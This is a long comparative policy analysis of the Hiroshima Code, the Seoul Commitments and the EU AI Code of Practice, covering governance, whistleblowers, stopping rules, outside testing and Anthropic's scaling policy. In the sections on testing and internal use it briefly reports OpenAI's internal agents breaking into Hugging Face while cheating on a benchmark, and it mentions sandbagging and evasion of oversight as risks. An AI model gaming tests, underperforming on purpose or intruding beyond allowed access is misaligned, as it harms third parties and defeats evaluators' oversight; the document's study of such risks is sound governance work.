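In the assessment, the company first considers whether the framework is appropriate for the risks of its models, both as people use them now and as it expects them to be used over the next twelve months. It then records any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them. If it sees a risk of further lapses, it must draw up a plan to correct them.

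The second draft was stricter about these assessments. Signatories would have had to assess their framework's adequacy every six months and give the AI Office access to the result within five business days. In the final text, the duty to give access (Measure 1.4) covers the framework and its updates but not the assessment. A company can therefore keep the record of its own lapses internal until the AI Office asks for it, unless the lapses lead to a change in the framework. Every update needs a changelog explaining how and why the company changed the framework, with a version number and a date.

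Under the much looser Seoul rule, companies' approaches "may evolve" if the companies publish their reasons. The companies did not promise that changes would only increase safety. A company could remove a test it found too slow from its framework, publish a paragraph explaining why, and still comply with the text.

An EU signatory could remove the test too, but it would have to explain the change to the AI Office and keep the framework "at least state-of-the-art". If its competitors still ran the test, the AI Office could argue that the new version fell below that standard. The Seoul companies have promised to always publish their reasons for such a change, whereas EU signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and updates only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Under the Hiroshima Code, organisations should update their policies "regularly", but the Code sets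 no interval and does not require them to explain what changed.

### Who answers for risk inside the company?

The Hiroshima Code of Conduct addresses accountability mainly through staff training. Under Action 5, organisations should have policies, procedures and training so that staff know their duties and the organisation's risk management practices. The preamble encourages internal governance structures, including ways for an organisation to assess itself. The Code doesn't call for any particular person or body to be accountable, so an organisation could train every employee well and still have nobody with the authority to delay a release.

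Under paragraph VI, the Seoul companies assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" and keep their internal governance under review. This is more demanding, since someone must be given responsibility. But the companies did not commit to separating roles, so the executive who runs product development could also decide whether the product is safe.

In Commitment 8 of the EU Code, the drafters divide the work into four kinds of responsibility and describe who might hold each one:

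- Oversight means supervising how the company manages systemic risk. It goes to a committee of the board, such as a risk committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- Ownership means managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents. It goes to the executives whose work may create the risks, such as the head of research, and they pass parts of it down to their managers.
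- Support and monitoring means helping with that work and checking it, including by conducting risk assessments. It goes to a different executive, such as a chief risk officer.
- Assurance means telling the board, or the independent body, whether the whole arrangement is adequate. It goes to someone such as a chief audit executive, with the help of internal auditors and, where appropriate, external ones.

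The executive in charge of monitoring "must not also be responsible" for activities such as research and product development that may produce systemic risk, because someone whose success depends on launching models is poorly placed to judge whether a launch is too dangerous. The people who build the models are still responsible for the risks, so the head of research can't leave safety to another department.

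This separation is worded as "must not", but it is part of just one arrangement that would satisfy Measure 8.1. A signatory that follows the whole arrangement, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have met the measure. The measure itself requires signatories to define the four responsibilities clearly and allocate them in a way that suits the company's structure. A signatory could give monitoring to its head of product, but it would lose the presumption of compliance and have to defend the choice to the AI Office. For small and medium-sized companies, the arrangement requires only one executive with the monitoring task and does not repeat the ban on combining roles.

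The structure comes from ordinary corporate risk management. The second draft cited the Institute of Internal Auditors' "Three Lines model", in which operational managers own risks, a second group monitors them and internal auditors check both. One indicator in that draft was that larger companies had appointed a chief risk officer or equivalent, but the final text mentions this post only as an example.

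Under Measure 8.2, the company's management bodies must also oversee the allocation of resources to these people. The resources include staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a safety team can't test a large model properly without enough of it, however many people the team has. The Seoul promise of "sufficient resources" could cover the same things, but the companies did not list them.

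### Risk culture and whistleblowers

Measure 8.3 of the EU Code commits signatories to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to take appropriate steps to ensure that those responsible for systemic risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. It gives seven example indicators of such a culture, including that managers allow staff to challenge decisions and that anonymous surveys find staff are comfortable raising concerns.

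The last two examples concern whistleblowers. In one, the company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year. In the other, it does not retaliate, whether by dismissal, demotion, legal action or a hostile working environment, against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe is true. The Hiroshima Code and the Seoul Commitments do not mention whistleblowers. Both refer to employees as possible "insider threats" to the model's security.

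Earlier drafts of the EU code had a separate commitment on whistleblowers. The second draft (Commitment 18) required signatories with more than 50 employees to set up reporting channels and protect those who used them, in line with the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive. It listed the directive's main duties, such as confidential channels, acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months.

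The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., March 2025) replaced this with a shorter promise. In Commitment II.13, signatories commit not to retaliate against "any worker" who informs the AI Office or, as appropriate, national authorities about systemic risks. They would also tell workers at least once a year about any AI Office mailbox for such reports.

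Soder and Prović regard the final version as a step back because it "only references" the EU directive, which probably would not protect employees outside the EU, such as those in the United States. They overlook the examples in Measure 8.3, which still include a fairly detailed ban on retaliation. The ban covers "any person" with information from work done for the company, which could include a contractor. But Soder and Prović are right that the protection is weaker, because the drafters moved it from a commitment to a list of indicators joined by "and/or".

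The change from the third draft to the final text matters most to someone like an engineer in San Francisco who tells the AI Office that her employer has understated what its model can do in a cyber-attack. If the company dismissed her, it would have broken Commitment II.13 of the third draft. Under the final text, the AI Office could treat the dismissal as evidence of an unhealthy risk culture, but the company could reply that its survey results were good, its reporting channels were well used and no single indicator is compulsory. Most of the leading American developers have signed the Code, so her position is not unusual.

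Dropping the commitment matters less inside the EU, since the directive binds companies whether or not the Code repeats it. Even there, the commitment would have filled a gap for a year. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Commission said that the directive's protection against retaliation would not automatically cover reports of AI Act breaches until 2 August 2026. Until then, people who reported a breach had to rely mainly on confidentiality. Karl Koch, founder of the AI whistleblower initiative, argued in Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* that existing protection for reports about product safety might already cover some AI concerns.

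Workers can report to the AI Office through a confidential channel, much like the mailbox the drafters had in mind. The third draft would require companies to tell their workers about this channel every year, but the corresponding example in Measure 8.3 mentions only the company's own policy. An engineer in San Francisco can use the channel if she hears of it, but the AI Office may be able to do little to protect her afterwards. Koch pointed to a similar problem in the United States, where regulators accept tips from abroad but have limited power to protect the people who send them.

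## When must a developer stop?

The Seoul Commitments and the EU Code both contain a rule for what a developer must do when it judges a risk to be too high, and both let the developer set that threshold. The Hiroshima Code has only a general warning.

### The Hiroshima warning and the Seoul promise

In the preamble of the Hiroshima Code, the G7 call it "not acceptable" to build or release advanced systems "in ways that" help terrorists or other criminals, weaken democratic values, or create "substantial risks" to human rights, safety or security. The Code does not explain how large a risk must be to count as substantial, who should judge that, or what a developer should do next. Action 1 sets a slightly different standard, that systems should not pose "unreasonable risks", which the Code does not define either.

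The words "in ways that" weaken the warning, because a developer with an alarming test result can respond by changing how it releases the model, for example by vetting customers. The warning rules out a system altogether only if every way of building or releasing it would pose a substantial risk, and the developer decides whether that is the case.

The Seoul companies promise more, in paragraphs II to IV of the text in AGORA's archive. A company first sets thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". It checks whether its model has crossed or is approaching a threshold, and explains how it will keep risks within the thresholds. It also sets out a process for a model that reaches a threshold, which must allow further development and deployment only if the company assesses that the risk remaining after mitigation would stay below the threshold.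 The companies commit not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if, "in the extreme", no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold.

A dangerous capability therefore doesn't stop a release by itself. A company may sell a model that could help a novice make a pathogen if it judges that its filters will prevent this. The promise about extreme cases partly repeats the sentence before it, which already rules out going ahead when the remaining risk is too high. The main difference is that companies "intend to follow" the processes they set out, but "commit" not to build or release a model whose risks they cannot contain. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired one of the groups that wrote the EU safety chapter, particularly welcomed this promise in May 2024 but thought it would need regulation behind it.

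### The EU test, step by step

Under Measures 4.1 and 4.2 of the EU Code, a signatory may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The Code also sets out how the signatory must decide this.

Under the EU Code of Practice, a signatory first defines measurable systemic risk tiers for each risk it has identified. The tiers must be based on the model's capabilities, though the signatory can add other measures, such as the model's behavioural tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so a signatory whose model has reached every tier must add a new one. If tiers don't suit a particular risk, the signatory can use other criteria, except for the four risks the Code specifies.

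Next, the signatory describes and justifies how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Reaching a tier does not by itself make the risk unacceptable. For example, a company could reasonably decide that risk at its third cyber tier is acceptable only with strict access controls.

The signatory must include a safety margin when it applies the criteria. The margin allows for three possibilities: the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and people may get around the safeguards. Suppose a company sets a cyber tier at solving 60% of a set of expert-level hacking tasks, and its model solves 48%. Better prompting raised scores by up to 8 percentage points after past assessments, and the company expects new tools to add another 6 after release. Adding both gains to the model's score gives 62%, so the company should treat the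 model as having reached the tier.

The EU Code does not fix the size of the safety margin, which must only be "appropriate" for the risk. The experience of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, suggests why a fixed number is hard to defend. Its safety framework once called for a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and a dangerous level of capability. The company dropped this in October 2024, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), because the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. An EU signatory faces the same difficulty but must still choose a margin and describe it in its Model Report, the safety report it sends to the AI Office.

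The signatory then judges each risk separately and also the overall risk, because several risks could each be just below the limit and still add up to more than the company should accept. The companies that signed the Seoul Commitments made no promise about overall risk. The EU Code does not explain how a signatory should add a small risk of a biological attack to a moderate risk of mass manipulation.

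If a signatory finds that the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, it must make them acceptable before it proceeds. It adds safety or security measures and, if necessary, withholds the model, restricts its release, or withdraws or recalls it if it is already on the market. It then repeats the whole assessment, starting with identifying risks, because a new safeguard can fail or create new problems.

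### Does "acceptable" demand more than "intolerable"?

In ordinary English, a risk can be too high to call acceptable and still fall short of intolerable. Suppose a model would make large attacks on hospital networks somewhat more frequent. A company that signed the Seoul commitments could regard this as regrettable but tolerable and release the model. A signatory to the EU Code that honestly described the risk the same way would have to reduce it before releasing the model.

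The EU test is also stricter when the evidence is unclear, as it often is. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company said it can therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but that the results do not prove the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the studies ended. A Seoul company in this position could conclude that nobody had shown a breach of its threshold and carry on. An EU signatory must show that the risk is acceptable, with a margin for the weakness of the tests. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, as a precaution.

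The difference in wording matters less than it might, because each company decides for itself which risks are "acceptable" under the EU Code or "intolerable" under the Seoul Commitments. A lenient EU signatory could accept a risk that a strict Seoul signatory would call intolerable. However, EU signatories must justify their criteria to a supervisor that can disagree, and must list the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail (Measure 7.2). Seoul signatories promise to explain how they chose their thresholds, but no authority is responsible for rejecting a poor explanation.

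### Who else has a say?

The Seoul Commitments are more demanding than the EU Code on outside influence. Under the Seoul text, companies should set their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate. The EU Code only requires a company to disclose whether and how outsiders influence its decisions. The company does this in its framework and also for each model, in a Model Report that records whether outside input informed the decision to proceed.

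EU signatories may still end up with similar tiers. The European Commission says the signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code coherently. They could use it to compare where each company sets its tiers, though they have no duty to agree.

Governments had planned to set some of the thresholds themselves. On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies made their commitments, 27 countries and the EU pledged to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. They aimed to have proposals to discuss before the next summit, in France. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), describes two capabilities that the countries agreed could pose severe risks: meaningful help to non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, and the ability to evade human oversight, for example by deception or self-replication.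 The United States signed, but China, which took part in the summit, did not.

Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said companies would set the thresholds beyond which they wouldn't release a model, while countries would work out where risks become severe. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, called international agreement on such "red lines" vital.

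The 27 countries do not appear to have produced the thresholds. The French summit in February 2025 ended without agreement on any. In October 2026 the G7's digital ministers agreed only to consider common methods for assessing AI risks, and a month later the signatories of the Paris Call committed to establishing a common framework. Both seem to be plans for work that the countries had meant to have well under way by early 2025.

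Under the Seoul Commitments, companies should align their thresholds with the international agreements their home governments have joined. The existing treaties on chemical and biological weapons ban the weapons but don't address how much help from an AI model is too much, so a company can comply with them and still set its threshold almost anywhere.

### A model that crosses the line during training

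Suppose a developer has set a cyber threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. Halfway through training, its new model does this in a test. The developer has not completed the filters it planned for the finished product. The table shows what each text requires of a developer that follows it. For the EU Code, the table treats the cyber threshold as a tier.

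| Stage | Hiroshima Code | Seoul Commitments | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Allowed, unless the developer judges that it poses substantial risks; it should take appropriate steps to mitigate the risk | Only if the developer assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold | Only if the developer determines that the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin |
| Internal use | As for training | Not mentioned separately; the same condition if it counts as development or deployment | The same condition, since Measure 4.2 covers "use" |
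| Release | Not in ways that pose substantial risks | Only if the remaining risk would stay below the threshold | Only after a full assessment finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable |

None of the three texts would necessarily require a developer to stop training. An unfinished model is normally on the company's own computers, where few people can reach it, so missing product filters matter less. The developer could argue that its security is good enough to prevent the model from being stolen or escaping. If it can't make that argument, the Seoul commitments and the EU code both require it to stop training until it can.

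The EU Code leaves some doubt about when its rule takes effect. A signatory must complete a full risk assessment at least before it places the model on the market, but during training it may need only lighter tests, and it widens the assessment depending on their results. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory will "only proceed with the development" if it has found the risks acceptable, so a developer that has not yet made a finding seems to have little basis for claiming that it may continue. The Seoul text has a larger gap, because companies assess risks during training only "as appropriate". A company that ran no tests at this stage might not learn that its model had crossed a risk threshold until just before release.

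Internal use is the clearest difference between the two. Companies often use new models on their own code well before releasing them to customers, and a model that can break into networks could do a lot of harm from inside a company's own network. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments never defined "deploy", so one company could include use by its own staff and another could leave it out.

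Instead of releasing the model to everyone or withholding it, the developer could offer it only to vetted security firms. The EU Code allows this if it makes the risk acceptable, and the Seoul Commitments allow it if it keeps the risk below the developer's threshold. Under the Hiroshima Code, the developer could also point out that the G7 recognise defensive uses of cyber capabilities.

### Anthropic's change of policy

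Anthropic, which had signed both the Seoul Commitments and the EU Code, changed its own stopping rule in February 2026. An earlier edition of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. But Anthropic had reserved the right to revise the pledge if other developers did not keep similar commitments.

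Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The more demanding safeguards are in the recommendations, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own. It now promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress:

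- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good.

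In other situations, Anthropic can decide to go ahead partly because its model adds little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. If the decision relies heavily on that argument, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it. Anthropic must also publish an analysis of its competitors and acknowledge when it thinks its own models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

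Anthropic's main reason is that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said in its announcement that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had moved slowly, and a single company might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

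This reasoning depends on whether a company's restraint affects its rivals. In the same announcement, Anthropic says the first version of its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. If competitors copied the stricter promise, they may also copy the looser one, which could cause the race that Anthropic fears.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if another company has released one first. The exception is wider, because the first promise to delay applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a comparable model. Anthropic need not keep that promise if it is unsure about a rival's progress, even if no rival has released anything.

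Anthropic softened the change a little in later versions. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and in the July version it says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases that the two promises don't cover. In November it delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, to January, to make staffing and technical changes, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular safety or security risk had prompted the delay. The policy permits such a pause but doesn't require it, so the delay is only weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it made a dangerous finding while it had a close competitor.

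#### Does the new policy fit the Seoul Commitments?

Anthropic's new policy fits badly with the wording of paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments. The companies promised processes under which they go ahead only if the remaining risk stays below their thresholds, with no exception for what competitors do. Under the new policy, Anthropic could proceed even after deciding that its safeguards fall short of its own recommendations.

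Anthropic has two possible defences. The first is that thresholds can take account of "other relevant risk factors", so a company could define an intolerable risk as one that its model adds to existing risks. But Anthropic's thresholds describe what a model can do, such as helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, rather than how much risk it adds.

The second defence is better. Companies may change their approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic published its reasons at length. If this clause covers paragraph IV, a company can withdraw even its promise not to release an intolerably dangerous model, as long as it explains why. That reading may clear Anthropic of breaking its word, but it also means that the Seoul stopping rule binds a company only for as long as the company wants to keep it.

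OpenAI made allowance for competitors before Anthropic did. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework let the company relax its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that such a release had happened, publicly announce that it was relaxing its safeguards, judge that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer.

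#### Does it fit the EU Code?

The new policy doesn't by itself breach the EU Code, because Anthropic addresses its legal obligations in separate documents, including the Frontier Compliance Framework. But the policy alone could not satisfy Measure 4.1, because none of its four capability thresholds covers cyber offence or harmful manipulation. The developer in the example above would have had no cyber threshold to cross under this policy.

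The reasoning behind the policy would be hard to use under Measure 4.2, which lets a signatory proceed only if the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable and has no exception for competition. The security rules do take other companies' models into account, since they exempt a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

A signatory might still succeed with a narrower argument, that its model adds little risk because attackers already have an equally capable one. Signatories have to gather information from outside their own tests, and one suggested method is to study what other models on the market can do. This argument is about the harm the signatory's model would cause, whereas Anthropic's broader claim, that the world is safer if careful companies stay at the frontier, is about the effects of stopping. A signatory could accept Anthropic's claim completely and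 still have a model with unacceptable risks.

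## Who has to test a model, and when?

A decision to stop or go ahead is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and a developer that tests its own model has reasons to find few problems. All three texts therefore call for outside testing as well as the developer's own. Only the EU Code defines who counts as an outside tester, sets a standard for the tests and limits when a developer can go without outside testing.

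### Who counts as an outside tester?

In Action 1 of the Hiroshima Code, the G7 ask for "diverse internal and independent external testing measures", with a combination of methods such as red-teaming. The testing should take place in secure environments, and developers should try to keep their datasets, processes and decisions traceable to support it. The G7 do not qualify "independent external" with a phrase like "where appropriate", so a developer that only tests in-house falls short of the text, unless it can argue that its system poses too little risk to need more. But they do not define "independent" or specify what external testers should be able to see and how much time they should have. A developer could therefore hire a consultancy it is on good terms with for a few hours of red-teaming and make a fair case that it had followed Action 1.

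The Seoul commitments mention outside testing twice in the text that AGORA archived. In the opening list of best practices, the companies commit to "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats. The red-teamers must be external but need not be independent, so a company could use a contractor that has no other client. Under paragraph I, risk assessments "should" consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves the companies some discretion over whether to use those results. The paragraph's examples of evaluators are independent evaluators, the companies' home governments and other bodies those governments consider appropriate. Neither the Hiroshima code nor the EU code names governments as testers.

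The EU Code defines an "independent external" evaluator as a person or organisation with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control, with contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies in place. The definition doesn't forbid payment, and charging a fee doesn't necessarily make an evaluator dependent on its client. An evaluator that earns most of its income from a single developer probably is dependent, but the Code sets no percentage limit on income from one client.

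### How good must the tests be?

The two older texts contain almost nothing about the quality of tests. In the Hiroshima Code, the G7 encourages developers to work with standards bodies on their testing methods (Action 10). In the Seoul Commitments, companies promise to take emerging best practice into account (paragraph V).

Measure 3.2 of the EU Code requires evaluations to be "at least state-of-the-art". The Code defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice, meaning what providers already accept as the best available. A signatory therefore can't defend a weak test by showing that all its competitors use it. The Code leaves the choice of methods open but gives examples, including question sets, red-teaming and human uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. Some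 of the testing must be open-ended, with testers looking for behaviour nobody predicted, because a fixed list of questions can only reveal problems its writers thought of.

Appendix 3 has the detailed requirements for a full assessment:

- *Rigour.* Results must be accurate within the test, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible by others. A high score on a chemistry exam is worth little if the model saw the questions in training. Even an honest score may not show whether the model could guide somebody at a laboratory bench.
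- *Elicitation*, meaning work to draw out everything the model can do. A model that fails a hacking task on its first attempt may succeed with better tools, more computing time and some extra training. Besides matching the skill of the attackers in its risk scenarios, the signatory must test the model with the kind of software that real products will give it. It must minimise the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test.
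- *Safeguards.* If the signatory relies on filters or refusals to call a risk acceptable, testers must try to break them.
- *Staff.* Teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. A PhD, a widely used evaluation method of one's own or three years of relevant work would each indicate this.
- *Access and time.* Testers should be able to use the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, as appropriate, see its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). They also need enough computing power, and engineers to fix bugs that make the model look weaker than it is. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

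The 20 days are an example rather than a minimum, but a developer that gave its testers only a few days would have trouble justifying it. The same standards of access, information and time apply to outside evaluators. A signatory may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' test runs without express permission. Without this rule, it could use them to train the next version to pass the tests.

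### When can a developer do without an outsider?

Under Appendix 3.5, qualified independent external evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the signatory's own tests. There are two exceptions:

1. The model is a "similarly safe or safer model" with regard to that risk.
2. The signatory has failed to appoint a qualified evaluator, even though it started its search early (for example, with a public call open for 20 business days) and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

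To qualify, an evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and proper information security. If it needs to see commercial secrets, it must also have agreed to protect them. A signatory that uses either exception has to justify this in its Model Report.

Developers could abuse the exception for a failed search, because a search can fail over contract terms as well as for lack of experts. A developer might offer a contract that limits publication so tightly that every serious evaluator refuses it. The Code doesn't cover this case directly. The AI Office could reply that a signatory offering unreasonable terms has not really tried to appoint anyone, and the Code's rule of interpreting each measure by its purpose would support that reply. Cost is not grounds for an exception, though smaller companies can ask the AI Office for help.

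#### Two successive models

Under the "similarly safe" exemption, a developer does not have to repeat outside tests on a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. The comparison must be with a "safe reference model", which either has been through the full process, with acceptable risks and a report to the AI Office, or was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. In both cases the developer must know the reference model well, as it does its own models, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

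A hypothetical developer releases model A in January after a full assessment with outside evaluators. In June it wants to release B, a cheaper version. B scores 70% on a short biology benchmark, where A scored 71%, and 63% on a hacking benchmark, where A scored 52%.

B can be exempt from outside testing on biological risk if the developer foresees no materially different way for B to cause such harm and knows of no difference, such as weaker filters, that would materially raise the risk. The developer must also leave a margin for measurement error. B has clearly improved at cyber offence, so the developer needs an outside evaluator for that risk. The developer must still run its own tests for both risks.

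If a researcher shows in August that A gives far more help with pathogens than its tests found, A stops being a safe reference model. The developer then has six months to find another one or complete the work that B skipped, so B could stay on sale into the following year without an outside test on biology. The stopping rule still applies during those six months. If the finding means that B's own risk is no longer acceptable, the developer has to act on that first.

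B can become the reference for a third model once the AI Office has B's report, and developers may disregard "minor increases" in capability that don't materially increase the risk. If a developer improves its models in small steps, these increases could add up beyond A before anyone outside the developer tests for a given risk again. The AI Office would see a justification for each step, but it would have to compare several reports to notice the total increase.

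### Outside researchers after release

Measure 3.5 of the EU Code gives outsiders a continuing role once a model is on the market. Unless the model is similarly safe, the signatory must provide an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators with "adequate free access" to:

- the most capable version on the market with regard to the risk;
- the version with the fewest safeguards;
- the chains of thought of both, where available.

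Access to the less guarded version matters because safeguards can hide a capability. A researcher who tests only the public product may see it refuse to help with a weapon, but learn little about how much it could help someone who gets past the refusal. The signatory can provide access through an online interface or on its own premises, among other ways. It must publish its criteria for choosing applicants.

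Signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find, which would cover a lawsuit or a blocked account. To be protected, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service without permission, unlawfully access or use confidential user data, use their access for seriously dangerous activities, or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws.

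That procedure can't let the company delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. A company could use the six weeks to repair a filter before attackers read how to defeat it, but it couldn't suppress the findings indefinitely without interpreting the exception too broadly.

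The protection covers "the" independent external evaluators, which most naturally means those the company has admitted. A student who breaks a model's safeguards through an ordinary account would probably have to rely on the company's goodwill. The 30-day limit is also part of the rules on monitoring after release. Appendix 3.5 has no matching limit for evaluators who test a model before release, so they depend on what their contracts allow.

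Neither the Hiroshima Code nor the Seoul Commitments has an equivalent protection for outside researchers. Both favour rewards for outsiders who report flaws, but a company could pay a researcher, close their account and forbid them to publish, and still comply with both texts.

### From training to release

The table compares what each text requires at different points in a model's life.

| Stage | Hiroshima Code | Seoul Commitments | EU Code |
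|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Not named separately | Risk assessment, as appropriate | No specific test |
| During training | Tests at "several checkpoints", which the developer chooses | Risk assessment, as appropriate | Lighter tests at trigger points, which the developer chooses and justifies |
| Before internal use | Not named separately | Not named separately | No full assessment, but the risk must be acceptable |
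| Before release | Internal and independent external tests | Risk assessment, which should consider outside results as appropriate | Full assessment, with outside evaluators unless an exception applies |
| After release | Monitoring for flaws, incidents and misuse | Risk assessment continues "across the AI lifecycle" | Monitoring, researcher access, and a new full assessment if the case for acceptability is materially weakened |

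Of the three texts, only Seoul's explicitly mentions the period before training. Before there is a model to test, a developer can use smaller models to estimate what it will be able to do, and plan its safeguards accordingly.

The EU Code requires tests during training, but these lighter evaluations can be automatic and "need not adhere to Appendix 3", so the rules on rigour, elicitation and outside evaluators don't apply. A quick test with weak elicitation may therefore miss a worrying result that would have led to a fuller assessment.

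The same weakness affects internal use, because a company may judge the risk acceptable from lighter tests alone. It could then run a powerful model on its own systems for months before any outsider examined it. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts. The harm came from the developer's own testing, and none of the three texts clearly requires an outsider to be present at that stage.

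### The embedded evaluators of 2026

That incident was one of two reasons that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gave in September 2026 for slowing AI development. The other was AI's growing ability to build its own successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". These "embedded evaluators" would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

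The pledges address two gaps in the three texts. Outsiders have no guaranteed role during the long period before release, and the outside testing concerns the model rather than the company's conduct. The Seoul companies need not let outsiders check whether they follow their frameworks (paragraph VIII), and EU signatories assess their own adherence, subject to the AI Office's supervision. Embedded evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims, as Amodei put it (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). A tester who receives a finished model for 20 days cannot tell whether the company skipped one of its own trigger points earlier in development.

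Anthropic has carried out its pledge in stages. On 18 September it chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. It acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. In October it admitted six staff from the non-profit METR. They have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

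Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may publicly dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. This is better than the EU rule in one respect, because METR has a right to publish even before a model's release. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes a three-tier scheme in which those on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic could not apply those terms to the researchers it must admit after release under the EU Code, because it can normally delay their findings for only 30 business days.

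OpenAI was slower and in October was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. The EU Code protects evaluators from retaliation more firmly than it protects the employees who talk to them, and embedded evaluators depend heavily on talking to employees.

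#### Are they independent?

An open letter from more than 100 AI researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, sets minimum conditions for evaluators, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The letter says AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or tie any payment to their findings. Accenture has difficulty meeting the condition on other business because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for the evaluation work, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds.

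The answer might be different under the EU definition. Accenture is a large firm with many clients, so it could deny any financial dependence on Anthropic, and the Code doesn't ban other business between the two. The AI Office would have to consider whether the joint group creates operational dependence, or whether Accenture's conflict-of-interest policies are good enough. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such personal ties would fall under the EU requirement for suitable conflict-of-interest policies rather than the ban on dependence.

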